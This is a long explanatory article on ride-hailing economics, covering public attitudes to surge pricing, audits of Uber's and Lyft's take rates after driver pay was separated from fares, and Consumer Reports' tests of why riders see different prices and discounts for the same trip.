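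Uber's policy of capping prices immediately in a major emergency depends on its staff. Uber says that four regional security centers watch for emergencies around the clock and "may immediately cap" fares once they identify one. The pricing algorithm updates every few minutes, so it can raise fares before staff cap them. Uber already had the policy at the time of the London Bridge attack in June 2017. John (2017) reported in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* that Uber suspended surge pricing nearly an hour after the violence began.

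Uber later agreed to a compromise in New South Wales, where passengers had faced high fares during a train shutdown in March 2023. The NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* says Uber will limit surge pricing during serious disruptions but keep some to attract drivers. The state's transport control center will contact Uber's security staff directly, which should shorten the delay.

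Repeated episodes also made people suspicious even when Uber limited surge pricing. Before a blizzard in January 2015, Uber capped its multiplier and promised its share of the proceeds to the American Red Cross. Fortune (2015) reported that at least one Twitter user still wondered whether Uber would hold back cars to show that surge pricing was necessary. After a bomb exploded in Manhattan's Chelsea neighborhood in 2016, Uber announced that it had turned surge pricing off well before customers complained about it. Fortune (2016) couldn't tell whether those customers were mistaken or complaining about earlier rides.

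### What explanations change

Economists often reply that people who object to surge pricing notice the high fare but overlook the rides they wouldn't get without it. New Yorkers missed such rides when surge pricing failed one New Year's Eve.

*Is the Price Right?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2022) tested this reply with 7,612 people in the United States and Canada. Each person read about a sudden rise in demand for a medicine, treadmills, hand sanitizer or hand moisturizer. In one version the company raised its price, and in another the authorities capped it. Some people also read that the higher price could attract new sellers or bring in stock from other places, and that the cap would prevent this. Of those given this information, 43.5 percent accepted the uncontrolled price, compared with 20.7 percent of those who were not.

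The economists' reply is therefore partly right. Many people don't think about supply until someone brings it up, and some change their minds when they do. The effect also appeared when the researchers showed the fuller story in December 2021 to people who had read the plain one that May. But more than half still didn't accept the price rise. *Is the Price Right?*, as published in *Management Science* in 2026, says a "significant divide persists" between economists' reasoning and the public's values even when the gains are explicit.

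Surge pricing might seem fair to fewer people than the prices in the experiment did, because participants read about prices that would ease the shortage or bring in more supply. In ride-hailing, the field studies all find that surges attract drivers who are already working, but not all find that surges bring many more drivers online. A company that describes every surge as a way to get more cars on the road is promising something it can't always deliver.

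An explanation can also inform people without making them feel better treated. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews an experiment in which explanations generally helped people understand an algorithm's decisions, but their judgments of fairness depended more on whether the decision favored them. A rider who has paid triple the usual fare has received an unfavorable decision, however clear the explanation. In *This is how Uber’s ‘surge pricing’ works* (Kedmey, 2014), one person reacting to the Sydney fares wrote, "I understand the way the business works", but still objected.

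Scarcity may have little effect on whether people accept a higher price. *Does everyone have a price?* (2025), which analyzes older survey data, found no clear relation between scarce supply and how acceptable people considered a changing price. For instance, when a shop charged more for umbrellas in the rain, people didn't care whether it was running out. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) reports a November 2016 survey in which 1,202 people rated fifteen examples of dynamic pricing and price discrimination (charging different customers different prices). Nine scored below neutral.

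A visible multiplier shows riders how far the fare has risen above its reference price. The 1986 surveys suggest that this provokes objections. When a car dealer responded to a shortage by charging $200 above the list price, 71 percent of respondents called it unfair. When the dealer had been selling at $200 below list and went back to the list price, 42 percent did. Buyers paid $200 more than before in both cases, but in the second they could see the change as the end of a discount.

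Upfront pricing makes the reference price harder to find, so riders may complain less about the same increase because they don't notice it. The evidence is indirect, since the car question tested how people react to a reference price, not to a multiplier on a screen.

According to an essay in Government Technology from Rice University's Kinder Institute, rapid swings in the surge multiplier make riders stop trusting Uber, because they don't know when to book or whether the company is overcharging them. One surge in Washington, DC, reached 2.3 times the normal fare on a Tuesday afternoon and was gone six minutes later. Uber's low ordinary fares also make its surge fares look worse, according to the essay, so a rider who paid $13 to get to a party will find $47 for the trip home outrageous.

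### Need, ability to pay and who keeps the money

Critics of surge pricing can accept that it produces more rides and still object that it exploits people in need, favors those with more money, or enriches the company. The surveys support these objections to different degrees.

Need makes people less tolerant of price increases, as the Florida students' answers show. Elias and colleagues found the strongest opposition to increases for health-related products. But setting the story during a pandemic did not change people's preferences, and most of the Florida students objected even without any hardship. Uber's emergency caps therefore limit the surges that cause the most anger, but riders can still make the same complaint about an ordinary Friday-night surge.

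Ability to pay matters less in some of these answers than one might expect. The UNICEF auction favored richer families as much as the ordinary auction did, since the doll still went to the highest bidder, but only 21 percent called it unfair, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary auction. Ability to pay may matter more for a ride home from a hospital than for a doll, and *Does everyone have a price?* notes that many people think fairness means giving everyone an equal chance regardless of wealth. It reports one result in which just 4 percent thought an auction was fairest.

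Some economists take this objection seriously and express it in economic terms. In *A Price Theory of Price Gouging* (Kominers and Dworczak, 2025), price gouging occurs in a competitive market when a price below the market-clearing level would increase total welfare. A lower price can increase welfare because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the gain from leaving money with poorer buyers may outweigh the loss from giving some goods to people who value them less.

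This is harder to apply to ride-hailing than to a hardware store. A lower surge fare takes money from drivers as well as from the company, and drivers may be poorer than their passengers. In a "wild goose chase", when drivers spend much of their time travelling to distant pickups, a lower fare would also reduce the number of trips. The argument for a lower fare is stronger when the surge isn't producing more rides and the platform keeps most of the increase.

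The objection about who keeps the money has the strongest support. In Elias and colleagues' experiment, people who favored price controls wrote that companies raising prices were taking advantage of customers and that the extra profit was exploitative. Holz, Jimenez Duran and Laguna-Müggenburg (2024), in *Estimating the distaste for price gouging with incentivized consumer reports*, tested whether people would act on this feeling. More than 75 percent of participants paid to report sellers who had raised the price of protective equipment such as masks, even if others were willing to buy at that price. They did so partly because they disliked the sellers' profits or markups.

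Riders might not accept surge pricing even if the driver received all of the increase. People in Elias and colleagues' experiment were only 4.7 percentage points more likely to accept an uncontrolled price when higher production costs had contributed to it, a smaller effect than expected under dual entitlement. People may also judge money that goes to charity differently from money that goes to a driver. None of these experiments told riders that a surge had raised their driver's pay and then asked whether the fare was fair.

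The closest evidence on rides is the April 2026 Consumer Reports survey of 2,183 US adults. More than half wanted most or all of the fare to go to the driver, and 2 percent wanted most or all of it to go to the company. The answers show that very few people would support surge pricing if the extra money went mainly to the company, but not how many would support it if the money went to drivers, because the question was about fares in general.

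Chet Mehta, a retired engineer in Austin, told Consumer Reports that he understood dynamic pricing but wasn't comfortable with it. He had "no clue" whether drivers were getting their fair share. He now takes more rides in Waymo's driverless cars, where, he said, he at least knows that no worker is "being gouged". Waymo has no driver to pay and keeps the whole fare, so Mehta seems to object less to the company's profit than to the chance that it comes at a driver's expense.

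## What happened when driver pay was separated from the fare

When platforms charged a fixed commission, drivers shared in every fare increase, and a platform could raise its own share only by changing the percentage, which people noticed. Forbes reacted with disbelief in 2014 when Uber set a 25 percent commission for new UberX drivers in San Francisco, according to *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’* (2025) from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers.

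Uber started separating driver pay from fares in the US years before most drivers there received algorithmic offers. In May 2017 it confirmed to drivers by email that in 14 major markets their pay no longer depended directly on what passengers paid, Fortune (2017) reported. Uber could charge more for certain destinations or times of day while still paying drivers by the mile and minute. It sent the email on a Friday, and drivers had to accept a new agreement by Monday to keep working.

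Uber now calls the gap between the fare and the driver's pay a service fee. The fee varies from trip to trip and excludes tips, tolls and some taxes. Uber tells drivers that it may be higher in areas with many drivers and few requests. Drivers there have few other trips to choose from, so they are likely to accept lower pay. Binns and colleagues argue that drivers have lost a reason to side with the platform against its customers, because a higher fare no longer automatically benefits drivers. One driver in their study said Uber was "robbing us and the customer".

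### An audit built from Uber's own records

Binns and colleagues measured the effects in the UK using personal data that drivers have a legal right to obtain from Uber. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, made the requests, and Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. 258 drivers volunteered records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with the nonprofit for two years and held a workshop with 15 drivers to help decide what to measure.

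The files included passengers' fares, which Uber doesn't show drivers in the app. The researchers matched payments to trips by time so they could work out Uber's cut of each fare. They couldn't do this for the year starting in February 2022, because the fare field stopped matching what passengers paid.

| Measure | Before separate pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged-in hour, after inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
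| Pay per hour spent driving to pickups or carrying passengers, after inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per driver hour on trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. The last row compares January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024. The take rates use the full fare before promotions and leave out third-party fees. None of these figures accounts for insurance, fuel or maintenance, which British drivers pay for themselves.

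### Most of the lost pay was waiting time

Drivers' real pay fell by 14 percent per logged-in hour but by only 3 percent per hour spent driving to pickups or carrying passengers. Based on these figures, utilization, the share of logged-in time spent on those two activities, fell from about 60 percent to 53 percent. If utilization had stayed at 60 percent, pay would have dropped to about £21.54 per logged-in hour instead of £19.06. On this calculation, extra standby time accounts for about £2.50 of the £3.14 that drivers lost per logged-in hour.

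It is harder to blame the pricing algorithm for the whole loss because standby time depends on how many drivers compete for the available requests, and drivers at the workshop complained of a recruitment drive that had put "10,000 new drivers on the road". Uber could have caused the same loss by recruiting too many drivers under the old commission. Separate pricing may still have contributed if higher fares deterred passengers, but we can't tell from the audit by how much.

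Extra standby costs Uber very little, because it doesn't pay British drivers for that time. "They have no cost, but we have cost," one driver said. Having more idle cars nearby is convenient for passengers but takes up drivers' time. Standby also makes it harder for drivers to refuse a poor offer. A driver at the workshop described waiting for requests and wondering, "is it because I just rejected two just now?"

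Uber does not count standby as working time in the UK. But HR&A Advisors (2025), in a study of driver earnings in Portland, Oregon, for Uber, included the time before a driver accepts a trip and called this industry standard practice. Logged-in hours can overstate idle time, however, because a driver waiting for an Uber request may be carrying a passenger for a rival app.

### How Uber kept more with the same average take rate

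Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable, and the mean of 25 percent in the audit supports this. The median was 29 percent, and the share varied widely between trips. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others the driver earned more than the passenger paid. Only 46 percent of drivers still received an average of at least 75 percent of the fare.

The mean take rate also gives a cheap trip the same weight as an expensive one. A 25 percent commission on a £10 fare and a £40 fare brings Uber £12.50 in total. If Uber instead keeps 10 percent of the cheap fare and 40 percent of the expensive one, the mean take rate is still 25 percent, but Uber collects £17, or 34 percent of the combined fares. Binns and colleagues found that take rates were higher on higher fares, which helps explain how the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips could rise by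 38 percent.

The 38 percent probably overstates the gain to Uber. The earlier period includes the pandemic, and the calculation subtracts driver pay but not Uber's other costs. The paper adjusts hourly pay for inflation but doesn't report doing the same for these amounts, and UK prices rose steeply between the two periods.

The University of Oxford overstated another finding when it quoted Binns as saying that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute." The researchers grouped trips by Uber's take rate and found that groups with a higher take rate had higher fares and lower pay per minute. But a high take rate means pay is low relative to the fare, so this grouping would tend to produce the same pattern even if fares and pay were unrelated. Grouping the trips by fare would be a better test.

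### Drivers who stayed throughout

The averages for all drivers could have changed because different people were driving. Binns and colleagues therefore looked at 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. Average pay for the 114 drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these amounts, unlike those in the table, aren't adjusted for inflation.

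The researchers divided drivers into those whose pay rose after the change and those whose pay fell. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, and the researchers take their later divergence as a sign of growing inequality, but dividing the drivers this way made some divergence inevitable. The groups didn't clearly differ in hours worked or years of experience. The drivers whose pay rose tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, but the difference was small.

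Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate the effect of the new pricing on pay, standby time or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed too. Comparing London with cities that switched later might have helped, but most of the drivers in the sample worked in London, and Uber hadn't announced the dates for other regions. The sample is also small compared with Uber's 100,000 UK drivers, and drivers who sign up with a workers' group may be unhappier with Uber than most. The researchers can directly attribute only the wide variation in take rates to separate pricing, because a fixed commission would have prevented it.

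### Could the old patterns predict the new pay?

Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this with linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted factors. Their models used more than 60 variables, such as a trip's distance, duration and time of day. The researchers trained each model on trips from one year and tested it on trips from another.

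They scored the predictions with R², where 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, so its squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2023 scored 0.89 on trips from 2024.

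Pay under the new system was therefore still predictable for someone with enough recent data. The researchers think drivers may gradually relearn the patterns, but until then much of what they knew about when and where to work could mislead them.

Some of the other scores complicate this conclusion. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, so the old patterns were still of some use. Part of the problem may be that Uber's fare field changed meaning in February 2022 and changed back a year later. A model that relied on the altered meaning could fail badly once the original returned. The test shows a sharp break in the records around 2023, but it doesn't prove that drivers' experience lost its value.

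### Higher and more disputed figures in the US

American estimates of the take rate are usually higher than British ones, partly because US platforms pay for commercial insurance during trips. Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, counts that insurance as part of Uber's share. According to Consumer Reports, he found that this share rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 42 percent by the end of 2024. GigU's *The Algorithm Scandal Behind Uber's $4+ Billion Cash Grab* reports that his 2025 sample included more than 24,000 trips.

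In 2026 Sherman analyzed about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa over nine years. Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber's share of their fares rose from no more than 20 percent about a decade earlier to over 50 percent in some cities. Fares and pay began to diverge in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' pay, and diverged further after Uber extended upfront pricing to drivers in 2022. Part of the gap therefore came from an ordinary pay cut, which Uber could make without lowering fares because pay was already separate from the fare.

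Sherman chose drivers who had worked in the same city for at least five years, mainly on UberX and mid-tier rides, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026). This makes it easier to compare years. But three drivers can't represent a national workforce. Sherman also found them through GigU, an earnings-analysis app whose business benefits from drivers' distrust of Uber.

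*FairFare* analyzed 76,625 Uber trips made between 2017 and 2024 by 45 drivers recruited through a Colorado union. The platform's fee averaged 30 percent of the fare. It peaked at about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24 percent in 2024, while Sherman's estimate was rising. Excluding trips on which Uber lost money raised the study's average, so the exclusion can't explain why its 2024 figure is so much lower than Sherman's. The study also couldn't determine when the pricing changes in Colorado occurred. The two samples are small and come from different cities, and together they don't establish a single national trend.

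The same project shows that drivers' impressions can be unreliable. Before seeing their own data, drivers guessed that Uber's take rate was 55 percent on average, but the actual figure was 33 percent. The difference in take rate between surges and other times depends on the measure. The most common take rate was much higher during surges, but the average was 31 percent on surge trips and 30 percent on all trips.

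In Portland, Consumer Reports measured ride-hailing companies' share of fares without company records. It gathered volunteer riders and drivers affiliated with a local union in one place, had the riders request trips until they matched with one of those drivers, and used receipts to compare what each rider paid with what the driver received. The companies kept between 43 and 49.5 percent of what riders paid. Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory analyzed Oregon trip data for Consumer Reports and found that Uber kept an average of 44 percent and Lyft kept 52 percent.

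Lyft says its own US take rate is "significantly lower than 30%". Like Uber's figure of around 20 percent, this leaves out insurance.

### Four take rates from one set of receipts

Drissi's six Portland trips show how much these figures can differ even when the arithmetic is correct. The riders paid $141.80 before tips, of which Drissi received $66.73, Uber received $58.41, and $16.66 went to city and airport fees. Without the government fees, the total is $125.14. These figures show no promotions.

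| What counts as the platform's share | Amount | Total fare used | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the driver didn't receive | $75.07 | $141.80 | 53% |
| Uber's part, without government fees | $58.41 | $125.14 | 47% |
| Uber's part, minus insurance at 21% of the fare | $32.13 | $125.14 | 26% |
| Uber's part, minus insurance at 27% of the fare | $24.62 | $125.14 | 20% |

Consumer Reports gives the second figure as 46 percent because it rounds the total fare up to $126. The 21 percent for insurance is an estimate by Gridwise, a company that compiles driver data, for typical Uber and Lyft fares in early 2026, cited in Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver* (2026). The 27 percent is Uber's figure for New York State outside New York City. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) lists insurance costs from 14 percent of the average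 fare in Colorado to 31 percent in California, but gives no number for Oregon.

Uber also objects that the riders and drivers in Portland were only a few feet apart. It pays drivers partly for the distance to the pickup, so these trips paid less than usual while the riders' fares stayed the same. The criticism is fair, because if normal pickups had added $2 to each of Drissi's trips, Uber's take rate before insurance would have been 37 percent instead of 47. But short pickups matter less than insurance, and they probably explain only a small part of the Portland result, since the Princeton group found an average of 44 percent for Uber in the Oregon trip data.

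Counting insurance makes sense when calculating how much of the fare reaches the driver, because the driver doesn't receive that money. But states require the coverage and much of the money eventually pays claims, so it makes sense to subtract insurance when measuring how much Uber gains from its control over prices. Sherman calls leaving it out "very misleading", and other experts told Consumer Reports that insurance is an ordinary cost of doing business.

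Outsiders can't easily check how much to subtract for insurance. Both companies own insurance subsidiaries that hold billions of dollars in reserves. Insurance Business (2026), covering findings by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, reports that about $4.1 billion moved from Uber's reserves to unrestricted cash. If Uber had set aside more than it needed for claims, it overstated its insurance costs and understated its take rate after insurance. Individual receipts don't help either. Sherman examined 120 trips by one driver, in the same car and on nearly the same route between Ithaca and Syracuse airport, and found that Uber's charge for insurance and operations ranged from $13.75 to $50.

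The same accounting may reconcile the Oregon analysis with Lyft's promise that drivers get 70 percent of the fare after outside fees. If Lyft keeps 52 percent of what riders pay, drivers get 48 percent. That equals 70 percent of the remaining fare if outside fees take about 31 percent of what riders pay. Insurance at 21 percent and government fees like Drissi's, at about 12 percent, would be enough if Lyft counts both as outside fees. Lyft can therefore meet its guarantee while a driver gets less than half of what riders pay.

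Uber says the gap between fares and pay has grown mainly because of insurance, taxes and government fees. Recent figures show that this can't be the whole explanation. According to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026), average platform fees per trip in the second quarter of 2026 were 14 percent higher than a year earlier at Uber and 26.4 percent higher at Lyft, while median fares rose by 10.3 and 7.1 percent respectively. Insurance costs per trip had been falling, and a shift toward premium rides probably added to the increase in fees. Drivers' gross pay also reached a record average of $15.78 per trip, so platform fees and pay per trip can rise together.

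### Does Uber set pay for individual drivers?

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues that systems like Uber's produce "algorithmic wage discrimination". Dubal uses the term for paying people different hourly amounts for broadly similar work, based on changing formulas that can use data about their behavior as well as supply and demand. The term applies even if the company doesn't treat people differently because of race or sex.

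Dubal objects to unpredictable pay as well as low pay, so the objection could apply even to a driver who does well on average. Drivers paid a published rate know how much another ten miles will earn them, but when pay is set by a hidden formula that keeps changing, working longer or gaining experience may not raise their earnings. Dubal compares this to gambling and argues that it undermines people's ability to gain economic security through work.

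In a February 2024 call with investors, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company had moved from flat time and distance rates to estimates for every trip. He described targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences or on "behavioral patterns that they're showing us". He said the focus would be "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

Khosrowshahi's statement could mean that Uber learns which drivers like airport trips and shows them more of those trips, at the same pay anyone else would get. It could also mean that Uber learns which drivers accept low pay and offers them less. His mention of price leaves the second possibility open, but he was describing plans to investors, so his statement doesn't show what the algorithm does.

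When algorithmic offers spread in the US in 2022, Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch likewise told The Markup that such a system could learn the lowest rate a driver would take. Toh added, "We don't have any evidence that Uber is doing this," and said the secrecy made it impossible to check.

The Oxford audit doesn't settle the question either. It found that drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more trips, whereas drivers who accepted almost everything might be expected to lose the most if Uber offered them less. But those drivers may have accepted more trips because they were getting better offers. A convincing test would compare what Uber offered two drivers for the same trip at the same moment, when both were equally far from the pickup. It would need to include refused offers, because data on accepted trips alone would leave out offers that were too low for anyone to take.

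A platform can push pay down even if it knows nothing about individual drivers. It could offer a trip at $8, then $9, then $10, until someone took it. Drivers who had waited longest might accept first, and the platform would fill the trip at low pay. A ban on using personal data to set pay would not prevent this.

### The case for separate pricing

Uber's main argument is that one percentage can't suit every trip, because Uber quotes the rider a fare before it knows which driver will take the trip. On a $20 fare, a 25 percent commission leaves the driver $15 whether the pickup is 2 minutes away or 12. With separate pricing, Uber could pay $13 for the near pickup and $17 for the far one. If the two were equally common, Uber's average share would stay the same and drivers would refuse fewer distant pickups.

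Separate pricing also allows Uber to pay a driver more than the rider's fare, as it did on some trips in the Oxford data. Some of the high take rates on other trips may cover these losses. An audit of only the worst examples would miss the drivers and riders who gained.

A platform doesn't need to separate driver pay from the fare to let drivers see a trip's details before accepting it, the benefit that Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* emphasizes. It could quote the rider $20, keep 25 percent and show the driver $15 along with the destination. Uber's stronger argument, drawn from Warsaw, is that once drivers can see what a trip involves, their pay has to reflect it.

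These are good reasons for the driver's share to vary from trip to trip, but they don't justify a larger total share for the platform. A company could vary pay by trip and still give its drivers a fixed percentage of all fares over a month. Higher insurance costs could justify a lower percentage if the company published those costs. A fixed monthly percentage would restore part of the link between fares and pay that existed under the old commission, although the company could still leave drivers waiting for hours without pay.

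## Why two riders see different prices for the same trip

A rider normally sees one fare and has nothing to compare it with. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check the same Uber and Lyft trips at nearly the same time, and the prices they saw differed on every route.

Most of the testing took place online. In *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), published by The Capitol Forum, the reporter Derek Kravitz says that between 33 and 65 people at a time looked up the same ride, generally within six minutes of one another, and sent in screenshots. Some had their phone's location settings on and others had them off, and some belonged to Uber One, Uber's paid membership. The tests covered 30 routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft. Volunteers also bought rides in 12 tests in Portland, Oregon, which supplied the take rates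 discussed earlier. Ten volunteers bought the same airport trip at eight different prices.

Consumer Reports sorted the prices for each online route into groups. On the median route, the highest price group was 42.4 percent above the lowest. Consumer Reports also judged 12.4 percent of the advertised discounts to be fictitious.

The June version of the investigation gave these figures as 49.8 and 10.8 percent. Uber then matched the anonymized data to its own records, identified the volunteers and pointed out three mistakes. Two people had entered the wrong location, and one had looked up Uber Reserve trips, which usually cost more than ordinary ones. Consumer Reports removed the faulty prices and recalculated the figures. The share of fictitious discounts probably rose because removing high fares lowered the typical fare used for comparison.

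Five prices from the Uber Reserve volunteer accounted for the drop of more than seven percentage points in the main result. That supports Uber's complaint that the gap between the highest and lowest prices is very sensitive to outliers, and the gap also tends to widen as more people join a test. Uber says that in the partial data it received, over 80 percent of fares before discounts were within 5 percent of the route's median. Many fares can be close to the median even when the gap is wide. On a Lyft route across Kansas City, about half of the 55 volunteers would have paid roughly $40, but seven saw less than $31 and six saw between about $50 and $65.

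### How discounts spread the fares out

Eighteen volunteers recorded Uber fares for a trip in the Phoenix area at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, the fares were roughly $55, $57, $58 and $60, so the highest was about 9 percent above the lowest. Thirteen of the volunteers had promotions. Three got 5 percent off, two got 10 percent off, and several got an exact dollar amount off, such as $8.24. The final fares ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, so the highest was $15.75, or 38 percent, above the lowest.

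Discounts therefore roughly tripled the gap in Phoenix. The 42.4 percent figure also uses prices after discounts, so it doesn't measure how much fares differed between riders before discounts.

Base fares differed on some routes. Thirty-seven volunteers recorded fares at 8:26 p.m. for a five-mile Lyft trip across Atlanta. Before discounts, one group saw $12.92 or $12.94 and the other saw $14.99, about 16 percent more. After discounts, fares ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

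### Telling the explanations apart

At least seven things could make two riders' prices differ, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The market changed between requests | Exact request times, with fares changing for everyone at the same moments |
| The phones reported different locations | The pickup coordinates that each phone sent |
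| The platform expected a longer drive to one pickup | The predicted pickup time behind each fare |
| A price experiment | Records of how the company assigned riders to prices |
| The testers raised demand themselves | The same route checked by 5 people and then by 50 |
| Personalized discounts | Fares before and after promotions, and the rule for who gets them |
| Personalized base fares | The same accounts seeing higher base fares again and again under identical conditions |

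Uber says its prices can change within seconds and that its app briefly holds a fare while the rider decides. Two people whose screenshots show the same minute could therefore have received their fares at different moments. The two groups in Atlanta could have resulted from a single Lyft price change partway through 8:26 p.m. or from an experiment with two prices. Because the screenshots show only the minute, they aren't precise enough to establish which happened.

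Location errors are a weaker explanation for the online tests. Uber says phone positioning can make two phones side by side appear up to 32 feet apart. But the online volunteers entered a pickup address, so their phones' positions should have mattered less. Choosing the wrong address was a bigger problem, as when one volunteer picked a different place in Florida with the same name.

Uber also adjusts the fare for the effort it expects a driver to make to reach the pickup. Kravitz says volunteers recorded waiting times, but Consumer Reports didn't adjust its analysis for them, or for driver supply, routes and traffic. Some of the variation in base fares could therefore reflect differences in the cost of serving each request.

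Both companies say the testers may have pushed up the prices themselves. Patil of Lyft says the company's algorithm treats many people checking one route at once as a surge in demand. Christo Wilson, a researcher who worked on the 2015 audit of Uber, told Consumer Reports that a few dozen people were unlikely to have such a large effect outside a very busy area. If the testers did raise prices, those who checked later should generally have seen higher fares than those who checked first.

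A smaller test controlled time and place more tightly. For CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms* (2026), eight people in a Los Angeles conference room opened the apps together and priced five trips. Their fares often differed by only a few cents. This fits the companies' claim that timing and location explain much of the variation, although a group of eight is less likely than a larger one to include someone with an unusual fare or a large discount.

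Neither company's reply to Consumer Reports mentions price experiments, but companies do run them on customers. Consumer Reports had earlier found that the grocery app Instacart sorted customers into groups and charged them different prices for the same products. Kravitz says Instacart stopped after the story came out. A company that assigns prices at random can charge two riders different fares without using personal data, and can then truthfully say that it didn't personalize them.

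Repeated tests would be the best way for outsiders to detect personalized base fares. Suppose two riders stand together and request the same trip at the same second on ten different days. If chance alone decided who saw the higher base fare, the same rider would see it all ten times in only about 1 of every 512 such ten-day tests. A consistent difference could still mean that an experiment had kept the two riders in different groups.

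Uber could answer some of these questions from the records it used to identify the volunteers, because those records should show when each request arrived and what data the app had about it. Uber and Lyft consider the factors behind their fares and discounts proprietary and don't publish them.

### When a discount saves nothing

Nearly half of the prices in the Consumer Reports tests came with an apparent discount. In a July letter asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate, Consumer Reports (2026) says it counted a discount as fictitious when the reduced price was still above the median undiscounted price for the same ride. On one Florida route, one volunteer saw an Uber fare of $98.95 reduced to $89.05, while another saw $65.95 with no discount.

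Uber objects that the median price for a route isn't the right price for every request on it. In Uber's example, the median is $10, but one rider's trip costs $12 because of conditions at that moment. A $1 promotion reduces the price to $11. This discount would count as fictitious under the test, even though the rider saves a dollar.

This objection is sound, so the 12.4 percent includes an unknown number of real discounts. The test can also miss misleading discounts. If a company crosses out an invented $15 fare and charges the usual $10, the rider saves nothing, but the discount passes the test because the price isn't above the median.

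A short trip in Miami provides stronger evidence than the overall percentage. Every rider without a promotion saw a fare close to $14.95. Of the 24 riders who were promised a discount, 19 would have paid within a dollar of that amount, but most of the "original" fares on the route were around $22.13. If ordinary market changes had produced the $22.13 fares, some riders without promotions should have seen them too.

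On the Florida route, a volunteer named Tessa saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced with $65.95, the same fare as Chuck's, under the words "Fares lower than usual." Uber says this message compares the current fare with past fares and doesn't advertise a discount. Experts told Consumer Reports that riders are unlikely to understand the distinction. Uber's explanation would explain why Tessa and Chuck had the same fare, but not why only Tessa saw the message.

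Lyft says it never inflates a fare before discounting it. In its example, one rider gets a discount at 2:00 p.m. and another sees a lower base fare at 2:03 because the market has changed. In the CBS test, one person with a 5 percent Lyft discount would have paid about 50 cents more than people without one. Timing is less likely to explain that difference because the phones were side by side and the participants loaded the apps together, but the result comes from only one trip.

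Under FTC guidance, a former price is a legitimate basis for a discount if the seller really offered it to the public, regularly and for a reasonably long time. Consumer Reports argues that a fare that changes nearly every second may never meet this standard. If, as Uber claims, no true baseline exists, it is harder to call its discounts fictitious, but riders also can't know whether a discounted fare is a good deal. M. Keith Chen, who helped create Uber's surge pricing and is now at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Consumer Reports that its data do show a baseline.

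These offers have become more common, especially on Lyft. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, analyzed roughly 20 million US rides from 2023 for Consumer Reports and found advertised discounts on 8.5 percent of Uber rides and 1.9 percent of Lyft rides. By 2025, the figures were 11.67 percent for Uber and 21.25 percent for Lyft.

### Personal data, patents and phone batteries

Uber and Lyft deny that they personalize base fares, and Consumer Reports doesn't dispute this. Uber says a rider's behavior and customer segment don't affect the fare. Lyft says it doesn't use demographics, saved addresses or credit card type, and that riders in identical circumstances see the same upfront price.

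Uber and Lyft both personalize promotions. Uber says it may use a customer's recent activity to choose offers, and that customers can opt out. Lyft may give new riders half off their first three rides, or offer a discount to people with a particular Chase credit card. The type of card can therefore affect what a rider pays, even though Lyft doesn't use it to set the base fare.

The companies' patents describe much more detailed uses of data. Lyft's include a score for how willing someone is to pay a higher price and a model that can use demographic information to predict a ride before anyone requests it. Uber's describe using how fast a person types an address, how they walk and the angle at which they hold the phone. One explains how a ride history could identify a single working parent. A patent shows that a company wanted to protect a method, but not that the company used it, let alone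 to set fares. The patents are a reason to ask for records of the data used to set live prices, but they don't contradict the denials.

Many riders suspect that Uber charges more when their phone battery is low. In a 2023 test in Brussels by the Belgian newspaper Dernière Heure, a phone with 12 percent battery showed a fare of €17.56, while one with 84 percent showed €16.60 (Fortune, 2026). Consumer Reports found many larger gaps between riders that had other or unknown causes, so one pair of phones can't show that the battery caused this 6 percent difference. A better test would switch the charged and uncharged phones between accounts and repeat the comparison many times.

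Uber says it doesn't use battery level to set fares or promotions, and Lyft says it doesn't use it to set base fares. Fortune also reports complaints from riders whose fares rose after they added gift cards or credits to their accounts. Those riders compared trips taken at different times, so ordinary changes in demand could explain the increases.

### Higher fares in some neighborhoods

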